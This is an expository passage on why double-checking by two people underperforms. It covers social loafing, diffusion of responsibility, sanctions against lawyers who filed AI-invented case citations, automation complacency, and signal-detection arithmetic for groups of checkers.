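Where hard work brings no reward, he recommends providing one, which can go to the individual or to the whole group. James Shepperd and Rex Wright promised some participants that they could skip a tedious memory task if their group listed as many uses for an object as a creativity test predicted. People in those groups worked as hard as people on their own, even though nobody could tell who had contributed what. An employer could reward a pair of checkers in the same way without tracking what each person did.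 Planting errors would let the employer measure the pair's performance, since nobody knows how many real errors a pair has missed.

When people think the others will succeed without them, Shepperd recommends making each contribution indispensable, for example by giving people different parts of the job. This remedy addresses the clerk's second link most directly. He also suggests telling people plainly that their work is needed, which takes little effort, but a checker who knows her colleague has the same files has reason to doubt it.

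Shepperd calls his remaining category, lowering the cost of contributing, the most speculative. He does not think making the work easier is promising, because people may get more done without trying any harder. For a checker, that may be enough. If one click opens the invoice and the payment record side by side, she will probably catch more errors in the same time, and her employer has little reason to mind that she feels no more motivated. Shepperd is more interested in the resentment of carrying a colleague, and in assuring people that the colleague is doing a fair share. He points out that this assurance can backfire, since someone who hears that her colleague is diligent may conclude that she can relax.

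No experiment that Shepperd reviewed had changed how necessary a person's contribution was while keeping its value the same. People who learned that their work was redundant may have stopped because they thought it would make no difference, or because work that benefits nobody is not worth much to them. The remedies can therefore work without anyone knowing which of these reasons they addressed. Shepperd doubts that one remedy would be enough, because making someone indispensable to a result she doesn't care about gives her no reason to try.

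Making each checker indispensable has a drawback that doesn't arise with rope pulling. The surest way to do it is to split the invoices so that each clerk alone answers for half of them. This removes the temptation to rely on a colleague, but each invoice is then checked only once. If each clerk catches 70% of errors when working alone, splitting the invoices catches 70%, whereas having both clerks check every invoice catches 82%, even if they lose as much effort as the shouters did. If each clerk catches 95% alone, the two arrangements catch the same share, and splitting the invoices takes half as many checks.

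## The view that each checker leaves the check to someone else

Under diffusion of responsibility, two clerks assigned to check the same invoice may both fail to open it because each believes the other already has. The clerks need not be lazy, and both may spend the time on other useful work. The idea comes from psychologists' research on why witnesses to emergencies sometimes fail to help.

### The seizure over the intercom

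*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) opens with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times reported in 1964 that at least 38 neighbours had watched the attack and that none had phoned the police, though later researchers have questioned this account. Commentators blamed apathy and city life, but Darley and Latané suspected that nobody had helped because there were so many witnesses. Each neighbour could see figures in other lit windows but couldn't tell what those people were doing. The neighbours therefore shared the duty to help and would share any blame for not helping, and each could suppose that somebody else had already called.

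To test this, Darley and Latané put students at New York University in separate rooms and had them discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. Some students believed only they had heard him, and others believed that one or four more students were listening too. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could tell whether anyone else had reacted. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave her room and report the seizure.

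| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Reported it before the victim fell silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one of that many witnesses would report it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the group's catch rate, calculated with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n from a footnote in Darley and Latané. Five witnesses did no better as a group than one, because each was much less likely to act than a lone witness. They were also slower. After 45 seconds, the victim would have had about an even chance of help from a single witness and no chance from five.

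The chance that at least one of two witnesses would act was almost exactly the same as the chance that a solo witness would. If a solo witness acts 85% of the time, a pair matches that rate when each member acts at least 72% as often, and these students acted 73% as often. The samples are small, though, and the 31% in the last row represents four people out of thirteen.

The students who did nothing were still concerned. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still hesitating and had never decided against helping. Almost none of the personality and background measures predicted who would act quickly, so an employer probably couldn't solve the problem by hiring more responsible people. Asking checkers whether the presence of others affects them may not help either, because students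 who believed that others were listening said this had made no difference to them.

EBSCO's reference article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three processes that Latané and Darley's research identified: diffusion of responsibility, audience inhibition (the fear of looking foolish in front of others) and social influence (taking other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong). The intercom ruled out social influence, since no student could tell how the others had reacted. The students still feared making fools of themselves by overreacting, but so did lone witnesses. The fall from 85% to 31% is therefore mainly evidence for diffusion of responsibility.

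### When someone helps anyway

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a little less than the 0.44 that Karau and Williams found for loafing. Fischer and colleagues' method assumes that the true effect is the same in every study, but they found that it varied with the situation, so the average is only a rough guide to any particular case.

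The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to people recognising dangerous emergencies as real more quickly and clearly. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and when the others present were real participants rather than actors who had agreed to stay passive. Experiments with passive actors may therefore exaggerate how much people hold back among ordinary colleagues.

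These experiments measure whether a given person acts, but a victim needs only one of the people present to act. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied whether anyone intervenes, using security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help in 90.9% of the conflicts, although on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders did so. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about a tenth with each additional bystander.

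The recordings include mild arguments, and the researchers counted a calming gesture as help. They also counted everyone except the two people in the conflict as a bystander, which would include their friends. The footage can't show what each person would have done alone, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory finding. It does show that when each person is less willing to act, the chance that someone acts need not fall, at least in a crowd that can see the fight.

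### What a checker can and cannot see

Two checkers in separate offices resemble the students on the intercom. Each knows about the other but cannot see what the other has done. Only one of them needs to catch an error, just as only one student needed to report to the experimenter, and they share any blame for an error that both miss.

But the students heard someone choking, while a missed error has no visible victim, and a wrong figure on an invoice looks just like a right one. Unlike a witness to an emergency, a checker has to decide whether to look before anything has alarmed her. If people leave more to others when the need is unclear, as Fischer and colleagues' result on danger suggests, they may do so even more with checks than in emergencies. The behavior of the crowd in the street isn't reassuring about checking either, because nobody there had to search for the fight.

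Other differences should make checkers more dependable than bystanders. Employers assign checkers their job, while bystanders have no assigned duty. Checking is also calm work. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) explain bystanders' inaction as a reflexive emotional reaction, in which distress leads people to avoid the situation or freeze, and they think it depends on personality. If they are right, some of what stops bystanders from helping would rarely affect checkers in an office. But checkers could still believe that a colleague has already dealt with the matter.

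That belief is hard to correct because a check that finds nothing often leaves no trace. A colleague's silence may mean that she found no error or that she never looked. Suppose that software makes an error in one report in ten, and that a colleague who checks a report catches nine errors in ten. If she checks every report, one that she passes without comment has about a 1% chance of containing an error. If she checks only half of them, the chance is nearly 6%. In that case, the next person, who takes her silence for approval, will underestimate the risk of an error about fivefold, so this form of social influence can mislead even when only two people are involved.

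### Belief or anonymity

Loafing and diffusion both lead people to check less when others are checking too, but different remedies should work against them. Individual microphones ended the loafing among the shouters, but a log with names on it should do less for a clerk who believes her colleague has already checked the invoice, because anonymity isn't why she skips the check. Telling her that her colleague hasn't looked at it should help more.

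An experimenter could separate loafing from leaving the check to someone else by having pairs of checkers review the same reports under four conditions. The software would either record each person's checks by name or not, and it would tell each person that their partner had either already checked the report or not started. Recording names should make the larger difference if checkers are mainly loafing, while what they are told about their partner should make the larger difference if they are mainly leaving the check to each other.

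Loafing and relying on a colleague should also leave different records. A loafer eases off across the whole batch, while someone who relies on a colleague skips the items she thinks the colleague has covered and may check the rest as carefully as she would alone. Group size may also affect the two differently. Most of the shouters' loss of loudness came with the first imagined partner, but the students' readiness to report the seizure halved again between two witnesses and five. If checking follows the second pattern, a fourth or fifth checker does more harm than the loafing experiments suggest. However, this comparison sets a percentage of loudness against a percentage of people, and only thirteen students were tested in the five-witness condition.

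The intercom experiment gives the belief account some support. All the students were anonymous, yet 85% of those who thought that they alone had heard the seizure reported it in time, so anonymity by itself did not stop them. But a sole witness can't really hide, since everyone would know who had failed to act, and Darley and Latané listed shared blame among their reasons. The Collective Effort Model also leaves room for beliefs about a partner. The two views therefore overlap, and naming a single person for each check, as Meta did in a trial with its code reviewers, can address both.

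### Signing without reading

Unlike most other checkers, lawyers who file invented citations have to explain to a judge what they believed about one another, as the Butler Snow lawyers did. Other filings went wrong in somewhat different ways.

In January 2025 three lawyers for a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes filed motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Rudwin Ayala drafted the motions, uploaded them to his firm's own AI platform, asked it to add case law, and didn't verify the results. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, and the local lawyer, Taly Goody, apparently never received a copy before the filing, although the motions carried the electronic signatures of all three.

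In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), Morgan told the court that he had relied on Ayala, the lead lawyer on the case, who had 15 years of experience and whose work had never raised concerns. He said it was not unusual that he hadn't seen the motion, and that he would have required a full verification if he had known Ayala was using AI for it.

The judge thought this made no difference to whether they had broken the rules. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that he has read it and made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and he cannot delegate that duty to a colleague. The judge also thought that anyone who read the motions could have noticed the invented cases, because their citations lacked references to specific pages and gave only the court and the year, while a citation copied from a legal database would give the full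 date. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for ‘Hallucinated’ AI Citations* reported that he removed Ayala from the case and fined him $3,000, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

In a response on 29 January, the opposing lawyers had already raised the possibility that AI was used. Ayala and his colleagues seem not to have discovered the mistake until the judge demanded an explanation on 6 February. Three signers had a written warning for eight days, and apparently none of them looked up the cases. The judge acknowledged that lawyers are busy. Each signer may also have left the check to the others.

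In a second case, the California insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at the law firm Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at another firm, K&L Gates, who worked the material into the text. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations or otherwise reviewed the research before filing the brief, according to the order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Roughly nine of the 27 citations were wrong, according to passages quoted by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence. Each firm may have assumed that the other had done the check, which would be diffusion of responsibility, but the same errors would have remained if the lawyers had lacked time or simply trusted the outline.

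The two courts assigned responsibility differently. In Wyoming each signer answered for the whole motion, although the drafter paid more. In California the retired judge handling the matter called it a "collective debacle" and sanctioned no individual lawyer. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 jointly and severally, the ABA Journal reported, so either could have to pay the full amount. On the diffusion view, the Wyoming approach is the better deterrent, because a lawyer can't tell himself that part of the duty belongs to someone else. But each signer already had the whole duty when Morgan's and Goody's names went onto the motions, and neither of them read a page.

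This fits the prediction that believing someone else has checked matters more than anonymity. The signers were named and personally liable, yet they still relied on a colleague. Wadsworth fits less well than it seems, because Morgan thought an experienced author's motion didn't need a reviewer, not that it had already had one. Butler Snow comes closer, because the head of the group read less carefully on the ground that a colleague had already been through the text.

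Sanctions orders are also a biased sample, as the story of the 38 witnesses was. A judge hears about a filing only when every lawyer on it has missed the errors. If a second lawyer finds an invented case before the deadline, she deletes it and the court never knows. Lawyers also file invented cases when there is no sign that they shared the check. The Wyoming judge cited two earlier orders in which a court had sanctioned a single attorney over AI-generated cases. Sanctions orders can show how relying on colleagues fails, but not how often it fails or whether filings signed by three lawyers are more likely to contain errors than filings signed by one.

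### Passing the check to the recipient

Morgan said he would have demanded verification had he known about the AI. A similar misunderstanding can arise outside law firms. A person who forwards AI output may expect the recipient to check it, while the recipient may take it for the sender's own work and assume the sender has already checked it.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534. From the answers, they listed the obligations that people expect of one another when they prepare, share and take responsibility for AI-supported work. They also cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to fix. These workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with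 it, so the effort a sender saves can become extra work for the recipient.

The 38% figure is based on recipients' own reports of poor work, so it doesn't measure how often senders skipped checks. Some senders may have checked the output and missed its faults. The figure also excludes mistakes that recipients didn't notice, which are the errors that matter most here.

Telling the recipient that a text came from an AI tool would correct his false belief, and on the diffusion view this should restore much of the checking. But senders have reasons not to disclose this. Choudhuri and colleagues describe research in which people trusted a colleague less after she disclosed her use of AI, and other research in which they judged her less competent. Workers also tend to assume that clients can recognise AI use, even when the clients want to be told.

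### How responsible people feel beside a machine

Experiments have directly measured how responsible people feel when they oversee machines. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. For each situation, a simulated AI greyed out any of six possible actions it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced one.

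Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had contributed less to causing it. Whether the others had two, four or six options made no difference. A second checker who can do little except press "approve" may be in a similar position to the participants with one option. She could in theory refuse, as they could, but they rarely did. Their single option had been safe in every round before the last, so they had little reason to refuse it. A checker whose colleague has always been right may also see little reason to refuse.

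Working with a machine can also make people feel more responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine that a bank's lending team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and left it unclear who had caused it. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. In the first study, 302 participants imagined themselves on the team and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. They gave themselves about 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Across the four studies, participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. They saw the AI as less free to decide for itself, and this accounted for the difference.

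People seem to share responsibility more readily with a colleague than with software. If that holds at work, adding a second reviewer at a bank may weaken each reviewer's sense of duty more than giving a lone reviewer an AI assistant would. However, Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and their participants judged an imaginary mistake after it had happened. Faas and colleagues also asked about responsibility only after the crash. Neither team measured whether people who felt less responsible looked less carefully beforehand. There is also reason to doubt that such ratings predict what people do, because Darley and Latané's students said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, although the experiment showed otherwise.

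## The view that checkers miss the same errors for reasons other than effort

Two people can each check as carefully as they would alone and still miss the same errors. Loafing and diffusion of responsibility don't explain these misses, because in both the checker would have looked harder alone. Suppose a scanner drops the second page of an invoice, which shows a discount, and the software enters the full price. Two clerks each compare the amount on the scan with the payment record and find that they match. Both have done the whole check that the firm taught them, but the firm still overpays, and a third clerk would pass the invoice too.

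On this view, if several clerks check automated output against a scan with a missing page, recording every click under each clerk's name would not help them find the resulting error, but having one clerk work from the purchase order would. The classic loafing experiments are then a poor guide to checking, because looking harder at the scan won't bring back the missing page.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

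Let q = 1 − p be the chance that one person misses a given error. Two people who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

The correlation ρ measures how far the misses go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both people miss exactly the same errors. To see its effect, score each person 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A score of this kind has variance q(1 − q), so the scores of two people with the same miss rate have covariance ρq(1 − q). By definition, the covariance is also the chance that both miss, minus the q² that would apply if their misses were unrelated. Setting the two expressions equal gives

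P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each person misses 30% of errors (q = 0.3) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% of errors, and the pair catches 80.5%. If ρ rises to 1, the pair catches 70%, the same as one person checking alone.

A correlation this high doesn't require the two people to influence each other. Suppose a quarter of the errors are hard to see, and each person misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, or 30% overall. Suppose also that whether one person misses a particular error doesn't affect whether the other does. Both then miss 81% of the hard errors and 1% of the easy ones, or 21% of all errors. The pair catches 79%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Out of every hundred errors, the second person catches nine that the first missed. About seven of those are easy and only two are hard, so an employer who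 hired the second checker to catch hard errors gains very little.

Loafing can produce the same total. If two checkers' misses are unrelated, the pair also catches 80.5% of errors when one partner's catch rate halves. A manager who knows only the pair's score can't tell whether one partner is loafing or both are diligent but share blind spots.

### Errors that are rare

Rare errors may be ones that everyone tends to miss. In the experiment that made the low-prevalence effect well known, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target of a search was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. An invoice system that is wrong once in 500 times makes errors at a fifth of that 1% rate.

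If two searchers missed targets independently, pairing them would nearly eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested pairing and six other remedies in a later study, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises. Pairing did not improve the detection of rare targets. Neither did making people respond more slowly, so haste was probably not the main cause. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also raised false alarms.

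The two searchers may have failed because both missed the same targets, but loafing explains their failure equally well, since they knew they were working together. The result for slower responses is better evidence that checkers miss the same errors for reasons other than effort, because it comes from people searching alone.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the answer affects how much a second person helps. One possible reason is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they report a target, which psychologists call a higher criterion. A lower criterion produces more detections and more false alarms, which would explain why the bursts of frequent targets raised both. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools the research on shifts in the criterion. If rarity raises both checkers' criteria,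 both will tend to miss the least obvious targets, and their misses will overlap.

People might also give up sooner because most searches turn up nothing. For searches through changing displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* instead attributes the misses to how strongly an item must stand out before the searcher examines it. A person with a high threshold could search for the full time and still miss the target, so the problem could not be detected from the time spent.

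Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give an explanation more favorable to checking in pairs. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and tracked how often their minds wandered. Two people's minds are unlikely to wander at exactly the same moments, so if mind wandering causes most misses, a second checker should catch many of the targets the first one missed.

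Motivation also matters to some extent, as the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* indicates. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, so experience doesn't seem to protect people. The effect may apply less to a clerk who compares two amounts side by side, because she knows where to look, and should apply more to someone who reads a long machine-written report for anything that seems wrong.

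### A machine that both people trust

Two people who check the same software also see the same record of success. If invoices from regular suppliers always come out right and handwritten ones often don't, each clerk learns this for herself and spends her limited time on the handwritten ones. When a regular supplier changes its layout and the software starts misreading the total, neither clerk is looking. Both are putting less effort into those invoices, but each would do the same if she worked alone.

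According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when they are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

A machine can have this effect on people who work alone. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five experiments, describes one in which 80 students worked individually on a simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events.

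Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The events were therefore easy to notice, and students with the aid overlooked them because they had come to expect an announcement. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Students who had the aid also underestimated it, believing it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling checkers how often a machine fails may therefore do little to make them check it.

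Students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to miss more of the unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. Skitka calls this diffusion of responsibility, though here the responsibility passes to a machine instead of a colleague. If both members of a pair hand responsibility to the same machine, they can miss the same events without relying on each other.

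### Crews against individuals

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. On the same flying task, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

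Each person or crew had six chances to make an error of omission, when the aid failed to announce an event. They also had six chances to make an error of commission, when the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, such as reporting a gauge in its red zone when it wasn't.

On average, participants made 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) concludes that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss what the aid had missed and to follow it when it was wrong.

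Skitka also varied the training. Some participants learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they had to, and others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

| Training | Errors of commission, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Explained both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a reliable difference, and it did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction did not reduce either type of error.

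If a solo student missed 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two independent monitors would together have missed about 0.6 of an event, or just under 10%. The crews evidently missed far more than that. But scores varied so much between participants that, by a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 0.7 of an event. If the two members' misses had a correlation of 0.5, crews would have missed about 1.2 events, an improvement slightly too small to detect reliably. The finding of "no difference" therefore rules out the full benefit of a second checker, but not a modest one.

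Loafing could account for the same result. If crew members' misses were unrelated, each member would have to miss about 55% of the events for the crew to miss 31%. Each would then catch roughly a third fewer events than when alone, about twice the loss that Latané and colleagues found when shouters believed they had one partner. If the loss had been as small as the shouters', the gain from working as a crew would have been at the edge of what the experiment could detect.

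The shared-miss account also has a difficulty with Skitka's study, because the participants were students in a single session who had not spent years in the same office developing the same habits. If some people rely on the aid and others don't, a randomly chosen partner will often be someone who doesn't, and the crew will benefit. Two partners' misses will overlap heavily only if some events are much harder to notice than others, perhaps because they occur while participants are busy with the joystick.

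Another explanation is that the co-pilot had to do multiplications, which solo participants did not. A co-pilot who looked up from one and saw a gauge in the red zone still had to tell the pilot, and in the simulation a gauge that nobody reset returned to normal after ten seconds. Some crews may have missed events because of these delays even though both members were trying.

Mosier and colleagues' 2001 study of professional pilots is the companion to this experiment. The researchers used a simulator at NASA Ames, a research centre in California, and found that errors caused by reliance on automation persisted in two-person crews, which extends the problem from students to trained professionals. But Skitka notes that the study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone. It therefore shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate the errors, but not whether a second pilot reduces them. Cymek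 treats the two aviation studies together as finding no advantage for teams, which is a fair description of the student experiment but overstates the findings of the pilot study.

### What would separate the accounts

Neither aviation study measured how often each person checked the gauges or map. Cymek and colleagues criticize the student experiment for this, and Cymek describes the loafing explanation in both studies as only speculation. The results therefore can't show whether crew members loafed or missed the same errors for other reasons.

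To separate the accounts, an experimenter would need a solo group and a record of what each member of a pair did. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Compared with solo checkers | If sharing the task lowers effort | If both people miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Readings each person opens | Fewer | As many |
| Errors each person catches | Fewer | As many |
| Errors the pair catches, against two solo records combined | Fewer | As many |

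Cymek and colleagues obtained the first measure by counting clicks. Click counts aren't enough on their own, because people can look for just as long and take in less, as seems to have happened when people inspected circuit boards alongside a robot. Measuring each person's own catch rate would reveal this lapse in attention.

The test in the last row needs no new equipment. Researchers could take the records of people who worked alone, pair them on paper and count the events that both missed. Nobody in these invented pairs could have loafed because of a partner, so any overlap in their misses would come from the events themselves, the machine or their shared training. If real crews missed about as many events as the invented pairs, having a partner would not have made them miss more. If they missed clearly more, something about working together would have caused the extra misses, and researchers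 could use the records of each person's checks to see whether it was reduced effort.

The pair's score alone can rule out shared blind spots as the whole explanation if the pair catches fewer errors than a comparable solo checker. Two people who miss exactly the same errors (ρ = 1, the maximum) still catch as many together as either would alone.

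## Do people find fewer signals and errors when detection is shared?

Several detection experiments include the solo group that the pilot study lacked. Participants watched screens or read documents without an automated aid, so complacency about automation could not have affected their performance. This makes it easier to attribute any difference between solo and shared work to the sharing.

### Watching the same part of a screen

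In a 1982 paper, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty had people watch a screen for brief signals. Participants who believed that their partners were watching the same section of the screen, and that the experimenters would pool everyone's reports, did worse than those whose individual scores the experimenters would see. The gap disappeared when each partner watched a different section, even though the experimenters still pooled the reports. It also disappeared when the signals were hard to detect.

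The people who shared the task were equally anonymous whether they watched the same section or different ones, so anonymity alone can't explain why only some of them loafed. Someone can expect a partner to catch what she misses only if that partner is watching the same section. Cymek similarly explains the effect of difficulty by saying that, on a hard task, people feel their contributions do more than duplicate a partner's.

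The effect of difficulty is harder to predict for people who have other work to do. Someone who sees a colleague doing several jobs may doubt that the colleague can do them all perfectly, and so keep checking. But the observer is probably busy too, and people working with a technical partner hand over more of a task when their workload is high. Cymek therefore found it hard to predict whether people with one task would loaf more or less than people with several.

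People watching for signals also work harder when their performance can be judged, even if only by themselves. *The Potency of the Potential for Experimenter and Self-Evaluation* (Harkins, 2000) describes an experiment that Harkins and Kate Szymanski published in 1988, in which some participants could evaluate themselves if they kept track of how many signals appeared. They did so, and performed as well as people whom the experimenter would evaluate. Checkers can rarely judge themselves this way, because they usually never learn how many errors there were in total.

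A group can do better than one person even if its members loaf. In early vigilance research, people sat in booths watching lamps that lit up in sequence, and pressed a button when one failed to light. Having several people keep watch was one of the three measures that helped most, along with spaced rest periods and supervision. However, this result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show whether each person watched as closely as they would have alone.

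### Missing an error or not reporting it

A checker can let an error through because she didn't notice it, or because she noticed something odd and decided not to flag it. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the checker flags an item when her suspicion exceeds a threshold, called her criterion. Errors arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct items look odd and some errors look normal.

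Her sensitivity is how far apart errors and correct items are on this scale of suspicion, in standard deviations. Researchers call it d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from two rates:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.524 and 5% becomes about −1.645. A person who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items has a d′ of 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17.

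Suppose this person starts sharing the check and now catches only 50% of errors. She could have lost those 20 points in several ways:

| What the checker does | Errors caught | Correct items wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks as she does alone | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| Looks just as carefully but flags only the clearest cases | 50% | 1.5% | 2.17 |
| Looks less carefully at every item | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
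| Skips two items in seven and checks the rest as before | 50% | 3.6% | 1.80 |

The second row could still reflect loafing. Flagging an invoice may mean writing an explanation or phoning the supplier, so a checker who is unsure about one may leave it for her colleague to raise. Her sensitivity is unchanged, so more time or better training would not help much, but telling her to flag anything doubtful might. In the third row, telling checkers to flag more would mostly produce false alarms.

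The skipped items in the last row lower d′ and make the checker seem more cautious, because she never flags anything she hasn't looked at. A researcher could mistake her for someone who inspects everything and has trouble deciding.

Studies of breast screening show why detection and false alarm rates both matter. According to Cymek, some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than a single reader, one study found no difference, and another found that the false alarms outweighed the additional cancers. None of them measured how long or how carefully each radiologist looked.

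### Real groups against an ideal group

In 2001, Robert Sorkin, Christopher Hays and Ryan West used signal detection theory to compare groups with the best possible group. Members judged whether a visual display contained a signal, and each group then gave a yes-or-no answer.

The best possible group does more than count flags. Each member reports how suspicious the item seems, and the group adds up the reports. If n members are equally good and their random mistakes are unrelated, the total difference between errors and correct items grows n times, while the random variation in the total grows only √n times. The group's sensitivity is therefore

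d′ (group) = √n × d′ (one member)

If two people each have a d′ of 2.17, an ideal pair would have a combined d′ of 3.07. A pair that treats either person's flag as decisive has a d′ of only 2.64, because it ignores how sure each person was. The ideal pair could catch the same 91% of errors as this pair while wrongly flagging about 4% of correct items instead of 9.75%. Two checkers could get part of this benefit by marking each flag as certain or doubtful and discussing the doubtful ones.

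If the members' judgments are correlated, perhaps because the same oddities mislead them all, the gain is smaller:

d′ (group) = d′ (one member) × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between the random parts of two members' judgments. If ρ is 0.25, two people together are about 1.26 times as sensitive as one, and no group, however large, can be more than twice as sensitive as one person.

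A group's efficiency is the squared ratio of its d′ to the ideal d′, so the pair that counts a flag from either member is about 74% efficient. Sorkin, Hays and West found that efficiency fell as their groups grew. They attributed the drop to members putting less effort into their own judgments, not to the groups combining those judgments badly. Ringelmann's measurements could not separate these two causes.

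Larger groups can detect more even when their efficiency falls. A group of four that was 75% efficient would be about 1.7 times as sensitive as one person, and a group of nine that was only 50% efficient would be about 2.1 times as sensitive. An ideal pair with unrelated mistakes is more sensitive than a solo checker as long as each member keeps at least 71% of their sensitivity. If people lost as much sensitivity as the shouters lost loudness with one imagined partner, they would keep 82%, and the pair would be about 1.16 times as sensitive as one person.

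A group's performance also depends on how it combines its members' votes. An earlier paper from Sorkin's laboratory, *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, describes groups of five or seven people who each voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. The groups performed best when a simple majority decided, and worse when a larger majority was required. The paper's theoretical groups showed the same pattern.

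If five people check the same items independently, and each catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items, their combined results depend on how many must flag an item. If one flag is enough, they catch nearly every error but wrongly flag 23% of correct items. If three must agree, they catch 84% of errors and wrongly flag about one correct item in a thousand. If four must agree, they catch only 53% of errors, fewer than one person would catch alone. The members could partly make up for a strict rule by flagging more readily, but only if they knew the rule.

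### Reading a document after someone else

*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) reports the experiment closest to office checking. It contrasts the engineers' assumption that safety rises in direct proportion to the number of backups with the psychological assumption that a person's effort depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is. Participants looked for errors in a document, alone or as part of a team, and the researchers measured the time they spent and the errors they found.

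Second readers spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can make people feel more or less accountable, depending on the state of the rest of the system, and that people who feel accountable can spend more time and be more accurate.

Spending less time after a good reader is partly reasonable, since fewer errors remain. Suppose a document contains 20 errors and a reliable first reader removes 18. A second reader who normally catches 70% of the remaining errors misses 0.6 on average, and if she eases off and catches 50%, she misses one. If a poor first reader removes only ten, easing off in the same way raises the number she misses from three to five. The readers in the experiment seem to have saved their effort for the second case, where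 it mattered more.

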